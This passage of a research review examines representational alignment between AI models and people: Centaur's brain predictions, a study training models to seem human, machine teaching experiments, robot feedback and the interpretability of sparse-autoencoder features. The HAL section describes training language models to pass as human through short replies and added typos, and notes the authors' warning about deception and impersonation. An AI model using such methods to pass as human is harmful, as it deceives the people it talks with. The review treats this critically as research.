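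Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every layer they compared. The correlation peaked at about 0.37. They conclude from this that training on behaviour had aligned the model's internal representations with human neural activity, and suggest that researchers could study those representations to form hypotheses about how people represent knowledge.

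The measurement supports the claim that Centaur's activations contain more information related to brain activity in this task, but it is less clear that they organise the information as people do. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the keys with their right hands. The researchers acknowledge that this may simply reflect Centaur's skill at predicting choices. A model that encodes which key someone is about to press can predict activity in the region that moves the finger, however the model arrived at the choice. Centaur also predicted activity better than Llama did in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, two regions involved in learning from rewards, and key presses explain that result less easily.

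A control like UnaligNet could test whether the gain comes from human choices or from familiarity with the tasks. It would be a version of Llama trained on the same experiments, but with choices made by an artificial player instead of people. If its activations predicted the brain scans as well as Centaur's, familiarity would explain the gain, whereas a remaining advantage for Centaur would point to the human choices. The comparison would still rely on a fitted regression, which can favour the wrong model, as the model recovery simulations showed for vision networks.

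The researchers also ran a test outside decision-making, to check that training on experiments had not damaged Llama's existing match with human brain activity. They used scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. The match was not damaged, but the correlation rose by only 0.007 (*p* = 0.045) when they pooled the layers, and the improvement was not significant in any single layer. The evidence for better representational alignment therefore comes almost entirely from a task whose structure was already in Centaur's training data.

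Other attempts to improve brain predictions by fine-tuning have had mixed results. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) cites some studies in which instruction-tuned models predicted brain activity better than their base models and others in which they did not.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that it is an "ascription fallacy" to explain a model's human-like output by the mechanism that produces the same output in people. For the two-step task, they list four things a human-like mechanism should have and credit Centaur with only one, the ability to keep earlier events available. Its memory has no human-like limit, since it can consult a whole session, whereas people hold three or four items in mind. Its parameters do not change as it receives feedback, and it has no explicit procedure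 for combining the spaceships' probable destinations with the value of each planet.

The memory difference is clear from the design. The last point is less certain, because Da Pelo and colleagues did not examine Centaur's activations. A network can represent probabilities and values without a component built for the purpose, so someone would have to look for these representations to know whether Centaur has them.

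Their experiments are also weaker than their argument. They gave five general-purpose language models a file describing the rewards, and the models' scores on the two-step task ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. But the file showed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which the human participants had to guess. When the researchers removed this information from two of the models, the scores rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that random guessing gives.

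In a second experiment, three language models wrote predictions of the activity in 14 brain regions at every decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the human scans. However, the models had seen an example of a typical pattern across the regions, and a model could score well by repeating that pattern each time. Repeating the pattern would fail on Binz and colleagues' measure, which requires predicting how activity within a region varies from one moment to the next. The experiment shows that a high correlation with brain data can mean very little, depending on what the researchers correlate.

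### Training a model to seem human

The Centaur study measured the model's activations, whereas *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) trained language models to seem more human in conversation and measured only the conversations.

They began with 557 games from a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and an AI and has to say which is the person. The human judges in these games were right 54.58% of the time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts and gave reasons for its own guesses, which the researchers condensed into 32 traits and later reduced to 16. To score a new conversation, GPT-5 rates each trait from 1 to 5, and the score is

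*H* = Σ *wᵢaᵢ* + *b*

where *aᵢ* is the rating for trait *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The weights came from a regression that separated the human speakers from the AI ones, with 77% accuracy. Brief, casual replies had the largest weight, 1.37, followed among the positive ones by small typos and uneven punctuation, at 0.71. Natural, idiomatic phrasing had a weight of −0.73, so the score measures what distinguished people from AI systems in these games and should not be read as a definition of human conversation.

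The researchers then generated conversations in which a model played a patient, scored them, and trained seven models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In the final test, 69 people played a doctor, chatted with two simulated patients at a time and chose the more human one. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 61.78% of its comparisons and the original version won 53.62%, but these figures include comparisons with a third model. The overall ratings imply that the trained version would beat the original only about 55% of the time.

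Many participants said they had looked for brevity, casual language and imperfections, which are much the same cues that raise the score. A model can shorten its replies and add typos without changing how it represents illness, pain or anything else it talks about. The model's representations may have changed, but nobody checked, and the participants' judgments could not have revealed a change.

Hasan and colleagues warn that developers could use their method for deception, impersonation, manipulation or misinformation, with "no direct way to prevent an intentional misuse". They hope that readable traits will at least help researchers see what the training rewards. That would help a developer who has the scores, but a person chatting with the model sees only the short replies and the typos. Sucholutsky and colleagues' concern about AI systems that people fail to detect therefore applies even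 when nobody has measured a model's representations.

### Beyond the experiments in Psych-101

Centaur would be more useful to an overseer if it also agreed with people in situations that nobody had tested. The evidence for this is mixed even within psychology. Simulating a whole session is harder than predicting someone's next choice from a real record, because each odd choice the model makes becomes part of the record for the next. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations in three experiments. In one slot-machine task, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.12 points on average, against 52.78), and in the two-step task it reproduced the spread of human strategies.

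*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), by Namazova and colleagues, found, however, that in some simulated sessions Centaur never adapted when the better option switched partway through the task. The paper also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this test. It predicted people's choices less well than a model designed for the task, and when it made its own choices, it kept following outdated rules far more often than people do.

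*Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur shows "wildly implausible behaviour" under simple experimental manipulations and absurd instructions. Jeffrey Bowers, who also worked on the pixel experiments described earlier, and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

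The smaller models trained by Oh and Gobet suggest how quickly the benefit fades. All fourteen predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments better than the best model without such training, but only three did so on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. Most of the fourteen were smaller than the model they were compared with, so size explains part of the reversal, but their nearly identical scores on familiar experiments did not indicate that it would happen.

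Centaur can be quite useful on tasks closer to its training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used a task that extended one from Psych-101 and found that Centaur's simulated choices helped researchers discover theories that also held for people. Participants received no feedback and each trial was independent, so errors had few chances to build up. The paper recommends turning to human participants as tasks move further from the training data.

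Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model had suggested that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average, in which a product's value is

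σ (*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ¼*x*₃ + ⅛*x*₄) + (1 − σ)(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄)

Each *x* is one expert's rating, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and the experts are ordered from most to least reliable. The parameter σ sets how much reliability counts. If only the first and last experts like product A and everyone except the first likes product B, the formula favours A when σ is above 0.8 and B when it is below. This new, human-readable rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

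An overseer could use a rule like this to anticipate Centaur's predictions in the same task. The rule would not explain how Centaur computes them, or help the overseer predict what Centaur will do when the products are medicines and the experts disagree about side effects.

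## Learning across matched and mismatched representations: three experiments

A person usually corrects a model by giving it examples, such as a correctly labeled photograph or a verdict on something it has just done. The model then extends each example to cases the person didn't mention, using its own representation of which cases are alike. If that representation differs from the person's, the model may apply the correction to the wrong cases. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compare the problem to a meeting between a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist. Both know the same materials well, but the alchemist would learn little from the chemist's demonstrations.

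Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, with various colleagues, ran three experiments on whether a shared representation makes teaching easier. In two, a machine learned from human labels or ratings, and in the third, a machine taught people.

### Corrections over a noisy line

The first experiment began with a mathematical argument. A teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob, have both seen the same *n* objects, and each has placed them in their own representational space. Only Alice sees a new object. She can describe it to Bob only by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the car?", so each answer is one bit. Labels fit this scheme too, because calling a picture a tiger amounts to saying that it is closer to tigers than to zebras, horses, and so on.

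Bob interprets each answer in his own space. Let ε be the probability that a randomly chosen comparison comes out the opposite way in Bob's space. Alice's answers then reach him as if over a telephone line that reverses a fraction ε of the bits. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, which is the amount of usable information per bit sent:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With perfect agreement, Bob needs on the order of *d* log *n* answers to locate the new object, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Over the noisy line, he needs on the order of (*d* log *n*)/C answers. The table gives this number for several levels of agreement.

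| Comparisons on which Alice and Bob agree | Capacity | Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The lower half of the table shows why a badly misaligned student can also do well. At 50% agreement, Alice's answers give Bob no information about his own space. At 10%, his space reverses nine comparisons in ten, which makes it almost as informative as one that preserves nine in ten. If Alice says that the new object is closer to the dog than to the car, Bob can place it closer to the car and will usually be right. The ability to learn from a few examples therefore forms a U when plotted against alignment.

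This only works if Bob knows his space is reversed. He could find out by comparing Alice's answers about familiar objects with his own, but someone correcting a model will normally assume that it interprets an example as they intended. If nobody notices the reversal, most corrections will push the model in the wrong direction.

The argument also treats disagreements as random, but real ones tend to be systematic. A network that groups pictures by background will misjudge many comparisons for the same reason, so giving it more examples of the same kind may help less than the formula suggests.

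### The test on 491 vision networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for the U-shaped relationship in 491 vision networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They measured alignment on six sets of photographs assembled by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. Their three measures were the Pearson correlation between the network's similarities and people's, the Spearman correlation, and the share of triplet comparisons on which the two agreed. The last two gave nearly the same results, with a correlation of 0.992. The Pearson measure was most strongly linked to performance, which suggests that the sizes of people's ratings contain information that their rank order does not.

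To test learning from few examples, the researchers trained small classifiers on each network's embeddings, using between 1 and 80 examples of each of 100 new categories. The five most aligned networks learned far better than the others at every number of examples, and the five least aligned generally did better than the five closest to the average.

The researchers found a similar pattern on images unlike the ones the networks had trained on. The table gives accuracy for groups chosen using the Pearson measure.

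| Test images | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that most networks misclassify (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but they come from five networks per group and don't account for how well each network classifies ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs correlates at between 0.81 and 0.86 with accuracy on these three sets, so the most aligned group may just contain better classifiers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on all 491 networks with ImageNet accuracy held constant. To test for a U-shape, they used the squared distance from average alignment, which is large for both the most and the least aligned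 networks. Its correlations with accuracy on the three sets were between 0.11 and 0.24, so it explains at most about 6% of the remaining variation. For one-shot learning, alignment predicted about 20%, which is a respectable share given how many other ways the networks differ.

The position of the U's lowest point is a problem for the theory. In theory it falls at 50% agreement, where the student's space is unrelated to the teacher's, but the test centres it on the average network. A network well below that average could still agree with people on more than half of all comparisons, and reversing its answers would then reduce that agreement. The low-alignment networks may have learned well for a more ordinary reason that involves no reversal. A classifier trained on a network's embeddings can give more weight to useful features that the raw distances hide, as linear probing does. All the networks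 in the BEiT family, for example, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

The benefit also depended on the subject matter. It was smaller when the new categories were greyscale pictures of clothing, and smaller still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that human representations may not help in fields such as protein folding, where people have poor intuitions.

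They conclude that alignment with people is often "a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data. But a correlation across existing networks can't establish sufficiency or show what happens to one network as its alignment rises. They warn that raising a network from low to medium alignment could do harm, but they didn't change any network's alignment to check. Retraining is a better test, though when Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in the AligNet study, most of the gain in few-example learning also appeared in a control trained without human judgments.

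### Robustness since 2023

Later evidence on robustness is mixed. An attacker can change an image so slightly that people hardly notice, yet cause a network to misclassify it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths prove, within their framework, that a more aligned network should on average disagree less with people about such images. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 networks, using 106 alignment and performance benchmarks from Brain-Score and a standard collection of four attacks at three strengths.

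Average agreement with brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in resistance to attack. Average agreement with human behaviour explained 7.1% at the weakest attack strength and had no reliable link to resistance at the other two. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with resistance to the stronger attacks. The best predictors were a few narrow benchmarks on texture and shape, including one that measures whether a network relies on shape when the two conflict. A general score for human-likeness is therefore a weak predictor of whether a network will withstand attack, though a score for one relevant cue may predict this better.

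Other recent results are more favourable. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision networks that match human brain responses better also tend to generalise better. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) cites work by Sundaram and colleagues in which networks tuned to human similarity judgments did better at counting objects, outlining them and finding a particular object in other pictures. These tests all measure performance, but a network can perform well without being any easier for a person to correct.

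### Learning which actions people condemn

The second experiment comes closer to correction, because its learners choose actions and receive a score for each one. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a household robot that gets a penalty for stealing candy. Its owner would then want it to avoid other kinds of theft and harm without having to commit each one first.

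Each simulated learner, or agent, gets a fixed table of similarities between actions. It predicts the score of an untried action from the scores of similar actions it has tried:

ŷ = *k*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

Here *y* lists the scores received so far, *K* holds the similarities among the tried actions, and *k* holds the similarities between the new action and each tried one. Suppose two agents have each received −2 for refusing to pay a taxi driver and +1 for buying a coffee, and both treat those actions as unrelated. *K* then drops out, and each agent's prediction is the sum of those scores weighted by their similarity to the new action. The agents differ only in how similar they consider stealing from a shopkeeper to be to each tried action. One gives it a similarity of 0.8 to refusing to pay the driver and 0.1 to buying the coffee, so it predicts 0.8 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −1.5 and avoids stealing.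 The other judges by setting and uses 0.2 and 0.7, because shops and cafés are alike, so it predicts +0.3 and may well try stealing. (The similarities and scores are invented, but the three actions come from the study.)

Wynn and colleagues first varied alignment artificially. They gave 50 imaginary actions moral scores between −3 and 3 and computed a similarity table from those scores. They then replaced the scores of 0 to 50 actions with random numbers, recomputed the table, and gave the agent this version instead of the original. Alignment was the Spearman correlation between the two tables, as in RSA. They measured learning speed by counting the choices an agent made before it picked the most moral available action five times in a row. They also counted how many different actions it tried and how many immoral ones it chose.

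Across more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, agents with higher alignment learned faster and made fewer immoral choices. Alignment had a correlation of between −0.61 and −0.74 with the number of choices needed to learn, and between −0.70 and −0.80 with the number of immoral choices. Below a certain level of alignment, agents did worse than a simple method that learns about each action separately, without using similarities between actions.

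The results showed no second upturn like the one in the U-shaped curve, but the design could hardly have produced one, because random scores move a similarity table toward having no relation to the true one, not toward its opposite. The design also partly guarantees the positive result. In the perfect table, two actions are similar exactly when they are equally moral, so the agent begins with much of what it is supposed to learn.

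### Real ratings and language-model embeddings

A second set of runs avoids this circularity. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as giving a prize to a competitor who stole the design. They asked 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were, without mentioning morality, and another 200 to rate the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. The agents' similarity tables came from 16 models that turn text into embeddings and from the similarity ratings of four GPT models. These tables had correlations of 0.06 to 0.40 with the human table, so none was close to fully aligned.

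An agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received a score after each. It then chose among the other 25 with no further feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the action below 50. The table gives the correlation between alignment and each outcome for five of the ten qualities. If alignment helps, the correlations with average score should be positive and those with bad choices negative.

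| Quality | Average score, while learning | Bad choices, while learning | Average score, new actions | Bad choices, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Alignment helped most with new actions, where the agent had to rely on similarity alone. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. During learning the benefits were smaller, and for morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty the more aligned agents made more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were actions scoring just below the cutoff of 50, while choices with scores near zero became much rarer. That is a reasonable defence, since most people would accept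 a little more rudeness from a robot in exchange for less stealing. It also shows how much a count of harmful choices depends on the cutoff.

Two further checks strengthen the result. In one, the researchers mixed increasing proportions of the human table into each language model's table. Performance improved for every model, and since nothing else about the agent had changed, the similarities must have been responsible. In the other, they built a table from the number of characters in each description. Agents with this table made 594 bad choices out of 1,000 while learning morality, compared with 38 for agents with the human table. When the score was the length of the description, agents with the character table did better during learning. The human table therefore helps an agent learn what people value, but it is not better for every purpose.

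### Helpful or a prerequisite

In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths go further and call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, meaning agreement between a system's goals and what people want. The experiments better support Wynn and colleagues' description of it as "helpful (although not sufficient)". Learning would fail without a prerequisite, but these agents' learning only got worse as alignment fell. The simple method, which used no similarities, could still learn the scores of actions it had tried, though more slowly than a well-aligned agent.

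The study's test of large language models also shows that a system can follow common moral judgments without a high alignment score. Nine models played the game in text, with a list of past actions and scores in the prompt. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and the worst averaged about three. Yet the similarity ratings of the three GPT models correlated with people's at only 0.30 to 0.40. Across all nine models, alignment correlated at just 0.1 with average score and −0.16 with immoral choices. Wynn and colleagues attribute these weak correlations to a ceiling effect, because developers had already trained the models extensively on human preferences. The models could therefore get most answers right from the start, so the test gives little evidence of how they would learn an unfamiliar value.

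The ratings may be a poor measure of what these models represent, given how far Llama's answers and activations diverged on the THINGS objects, and the models' real alignment may be higher. But that explanation would make it very hard to test the claim that alignment is a prerequisite, because any model that behaved well could have alignment that the measure missed.

The best-supported lesson for a person correcting a model is that corrections spread further in a model with more human-like similarities, so fewer are needed to avoid related mistakes. However, no person corrected the agents in these experiments. A program looked up the average rating and added a little noise, so the experiments didn't test supervisors who were tired, inconsistent or unsure. The ratings also came only from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

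### A teacher with a rearranged grid

The third experiment separates what a teacher knows from how the teacher organises it. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a task called GRADE, in which a teacher and a student see the same objects arranged differently on a grid. The teacher knows the category of every object and reveals one labelled example per category. The student then has to label the rest.

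The simulated teacher finds the centre of each category on its own grid and reveals the object nearest to it. The simulated student then gives every other object the label of the closest revealed object on the student's grid. In a small invented example with 18 numbered objects, the three left columns of the student's grid belong to category A and the three right columns to category B, with a dot separating the two categories. The teacher's grid is the same except that objects 3 and 8 are swapped, as are 11 and 16.

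| Row | Student's grid | Teacher's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2, 3 · 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 8 · 4, 5, 6 |
| Middle | 7, 8, 9 · 10, 11, 12 | 7, 3, 9 · 10, 16, 12 |
| Bottom | 13, 14, 15 · 16, 17, 18 | 13, 14, 15 · 11, 17, 18 |

If the teacher used the student's grid, it would reveal 8 as an A and 11 as a B, and the student would label all 16 remaining objects correctly. Instead, the teacher correctly labels 3 and 16, the central objects on its own grid. On the student's grid, 3 is in the top row and 16 is in the bottom row, both next to the border. Objects 4 and 5 are closer to 3, so the student calls them A, and 14 and 15 are closer to 16, so the student calls them B. All four labels are wrong, and accuracy falls to 12 out of 16, or 75%.

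Suppose a second teacher shares the student's grid but wrongly believes that 17 is an A. The centres of its categories shift slightly, but 8 and 11 are still the closest objects to them. The teacher therefore reveals the same two labels as a perfect teacher would, and the student labels every object correctly, including 17, which shows that a teacher who knows less can teach better.

The example also shows a remedy that GRADE did not allow, since its teachers had only one round. If the first teacher could see the student's mistakes, it could reveal two more labels, that 4 is a B and 15 is an A, and the student would then label the other 14 objects correctly. This kind of feedback is probably closer to how people correct models in practice, so a single round may exaggerate the harm from misalignment.

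### What 480 people learned from machine teachers

In the human version, 480 people played the student. Half saw a 6-by-6 grid of blank cells, and the other half saw a 7-by-7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs whose features changed gradually across the grid. The categories were either the grid's four quadrants or its columns. The two grids, two kinds of category and six levels of teacher alignment made 24 conditions, with 20 people in each.

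People generally labelled more objects correctly when the machine teacher's grid was closer to theirs. In the comparison that Sucholutsky and colleagues emphasise, a teacher with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8 did about as well as an error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3.

No participant ever met a teacher with errors, however. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so all the teachers were accurate, and the researchers simulated errors afterwards. They changed some of the true labels at random and marked people's answers again against this altered key. If a student had 90% of the labels right in a task with four categories, and 40% of the key then changed evenly to other labels, the expected score would be

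0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4/3 ≈ 0.55

or 55%. The published comparison thus combines a measured effect of alignment with a calculated effect of error. The calculation scatters the errors over the grid. A teacher who reveals only one label per category and gets it wrong could mislead a student about a whole quadrant, and a real student might react to an implausible label in ways that no answer key can capture.

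The results were also less clear when the categories were columns. The correlation between alignment and average accuracy across the six levels was 0.86 for the dinosaurs (*p* = 0.027) and 0.59 for the blank grid (*p* = 0.221), which could easily be due to chance. Many participants seem not to have expected columns, and some filled the grid with repeating, tile-like patterns instead of copying the nearest label. The teacher's arrangement of the objects was correct, but its assumption about how students would generalise was not. Matching a person's representation may therefore not be enough if the person generalises from it in an unexpected way.

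Diversity among students weakens the benefit. In simulations, the researchers gave one teacher a class of students with different grids and let it choose the examples that would raise the class's average accuracy. This worked very well with one student, but accuracy dropped quickly as the class grew, because no single set of examples suits every student, and then levelled off. The researchers also assigned 1,000 simulated students to 30 teachers according to both accuracy and alignment. The average student reached 39% accuracy, the same as when every student went to the most accurate teacher, compared with 33% for random assignment and 49% for the best possible assignment. The top tenth of students gained four percentage points from the matching, and the bottom tenth lost one.

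When a person corrects a model, the person is the teacher and the model is the student. The human experiment tested the reverse, so it is better evidence about a model that explains something to people. The model's true examples may mislead them if it picks the ones that are typical by its own standards. The evidence about correction comes from the simulation, in which an expert's accurate labels are much less useful if the model arranges the cases differently. The result about classes applies in both directions, since a single model that serves millions of people cannot match all their representations at once.

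### Teaching robots

Research with robots tests some of these ideas with feedback from people. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that picks up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, though its user wants the chips to stay whole. The usual remedy is to have the user rank many examples of the robot's behaviour and then train the robot on the rankings. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

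Tian and colleagues instead used the human feedback to tune the robot's vision network. Following Sucholutsky and Griffiths's definition of alignment by triplets, they adjusted the network until videos the user ranked alike had similar embeddings. The robot's software could then rate new behaviour by how closely its video matched the preferred kind, and generate further rankings itself. With only 20 human rankings, the method taught the arm to hold the bag by its edges. Across three tasks, with a bag, a cup and a fork, it needed a fifth of the usual human data. This is good evidence that correcting the representation first can reduce the human data needed for later corrections. But the representation matched one user's preferences in one task, which is much narrower than the general similarity that THINGS or AligNet measures.

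A person can also correct a robot's representation in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn these corrections into three kinds of edit: adding a feature the robot has missed, broadening one that is too specific, and hiding one that is irrelevant. For example, someone might tell a robot carrying coffee to keep away from the laptop, then explain that this applies to all electronics and that the table's colour doesn't matter. In simulations and with a real robot arm, the system achieved consistently higher rewards than other ways of editing features, and it needed all three kinds of edit. The robot's features here are explicit enough for a person's words to change them directly, which is seldom true of the activations in a large network.

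It may be easier to change the person's picture of the machine. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. A language model analysed what each teacher said they were trying to do, and the system told some of them where this did not fit how the robot learns. These people taught better than those who were told only how well the robot was performing or got no feedback, even though the robot's representation was no more human. They also understood the learning process better and had fewer misconceptions about it.

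*Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 statements by people who had watched robots learn by trial and error, and found some basic misconceptions. Such a robot has to try unpromising actions to learn their results, but observers often mistook this for randomness or a failure to learn. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". Observers tended to equate learning with visible success, so a teacher watching in real time might keep repeating a lesson the robot had already learned.

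## Whether people can understand the features of human-aligned networks

Observers who mistook a robot's trial and error for failure could see only what it did. People might misjudge a system less often if they could also see what it was responding to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Julien Colin, Lore Goetschalckx, Thomas Serre and Nuria Oliver tested whether people can understand what vision networks respond to. They showed people features from six networks and asked where each feature would respond in a new photograph, or what it stood for. None of the six had training like AligNet's, but they differed in how closely they matched human similarity judgments.

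### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

A network's individual units are hard for people to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated kinds of content. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. Suppose a network has two units and represents fur as the direction (1, 0), wheels as (0, 1) and water as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit then responds to both fur and water, and the second to both wheels and water.

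A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations to recover such directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write its two steps as

*z* = σ(*W*_enc(*e* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*ê* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_pre

Here *e* is the original activation, *z* is a longer list of feature strengths, and *ê* is the reconstruction. The columns of *W*_dec are the feature directions, the *b* terms are constants, and σ sets most entries of *z* to zero. Training brings *ê* close to *e* while using only a few features at a time. In the example, the activation (3, 4) could be 3 of fur plus 4 of wheels, or 5 of water. An SAE will tend to use water because that takes one feature instead of two, which is wrong if the picture shows a dog beside a bicycle.

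Colin and colleagues trained an SAE for each network on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The networks divide each photograph into 196 or 256 patches, and the SAE could use 38 of its 7,680 features (3,840 for the smallest network) to describe each patch.

Sparse features are not necessarily recognisable to people. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model use captions of image patches to guess what a feature represented, then predict the feature's activation on other patches. They checked this procedure in a user study. Its scores did not correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, and those measures did not correlate with one another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with partly random components did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such measures. These measures are therefore a poor substitute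 for testing whether people understand the features.

### Pointing and describing

In earlier studies, participants saw images that strongly activated a feature and images that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Colin and colleagues suspected that people could succeed by working out what the feature was *not*. They replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT. An earlier study had ranked ResNet-50 as easier to understand than the ViT, with scores of 83% and 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses that ranking, with the ViT 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own.

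The researchers' own tasks give participants no wrong option to eliminate. To find features that matter to each network, the researchers trained a classifier on its representations and took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes. They kept the three features that contributed most to the classification of each photograph, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. To show participants a feature, they used an image generated to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps of where in those photographs it was active.

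In the pointing task, a participant clicked where the feature should fire in a new photograph. The score compares the click with that photograph's heat map. Let *p* be the share of the map's pixels that the clicked pixel matches or exceeds, and *p*_μ the same share for the map's average value. Then

*s* = 0.5 *p* / *p*_μ  if *p* < *p*_μ

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ)  otherwise

If the average activation is higher than that of 70% of the pixels, clicking a pixel with higher activation than 85% of them scores 0.75, and clicking one with higher activation than 35% scores 0.25. Clicking a pixel with average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. This baseline is slightly strict, since random clicks would average about 0.4 in this example.

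In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the cosine similarity, computed with CLIP, between a description and crops of the nine photographs, each taken around the point where the feature fired most. Its chance level is 0.19, the average when the description and images come from different features. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, and the researchers set no chance level for it.

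About 440 people took part online. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks and took a normal amount of time.

### Which features people understood

The table gives the median scores and the average confidence. The pointing scores are multiplied by 100. The first two networks learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

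| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People did better with ViT-B than with any of the four foundation models, which are about the same size. They scored well above chance on pointing with all six networks, so the networks' features are meaningful to people.

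Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. For an overseer, this is worse than low scores alone, because someone who knows they don't understand a feature can be careful with it.

The researchers then looked for properties of the networks that correlated with these scores. Only the correlations in the first and last rows of the table below are statistically significant. NIGHTS is another collection of fine-grained similarity judgments.

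| Property of the network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained agreement with people, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse-grained agreement, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine-grained agreement, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine-grained agreement, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Use of the image regions people attend to | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
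| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Focal activation | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Networks that group broad categories as people do had features that people understood better. Matching people's finer distinctions, or relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, made no clear difference. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can use the same parts of a picture as people and still encode them in a way people can't understand.

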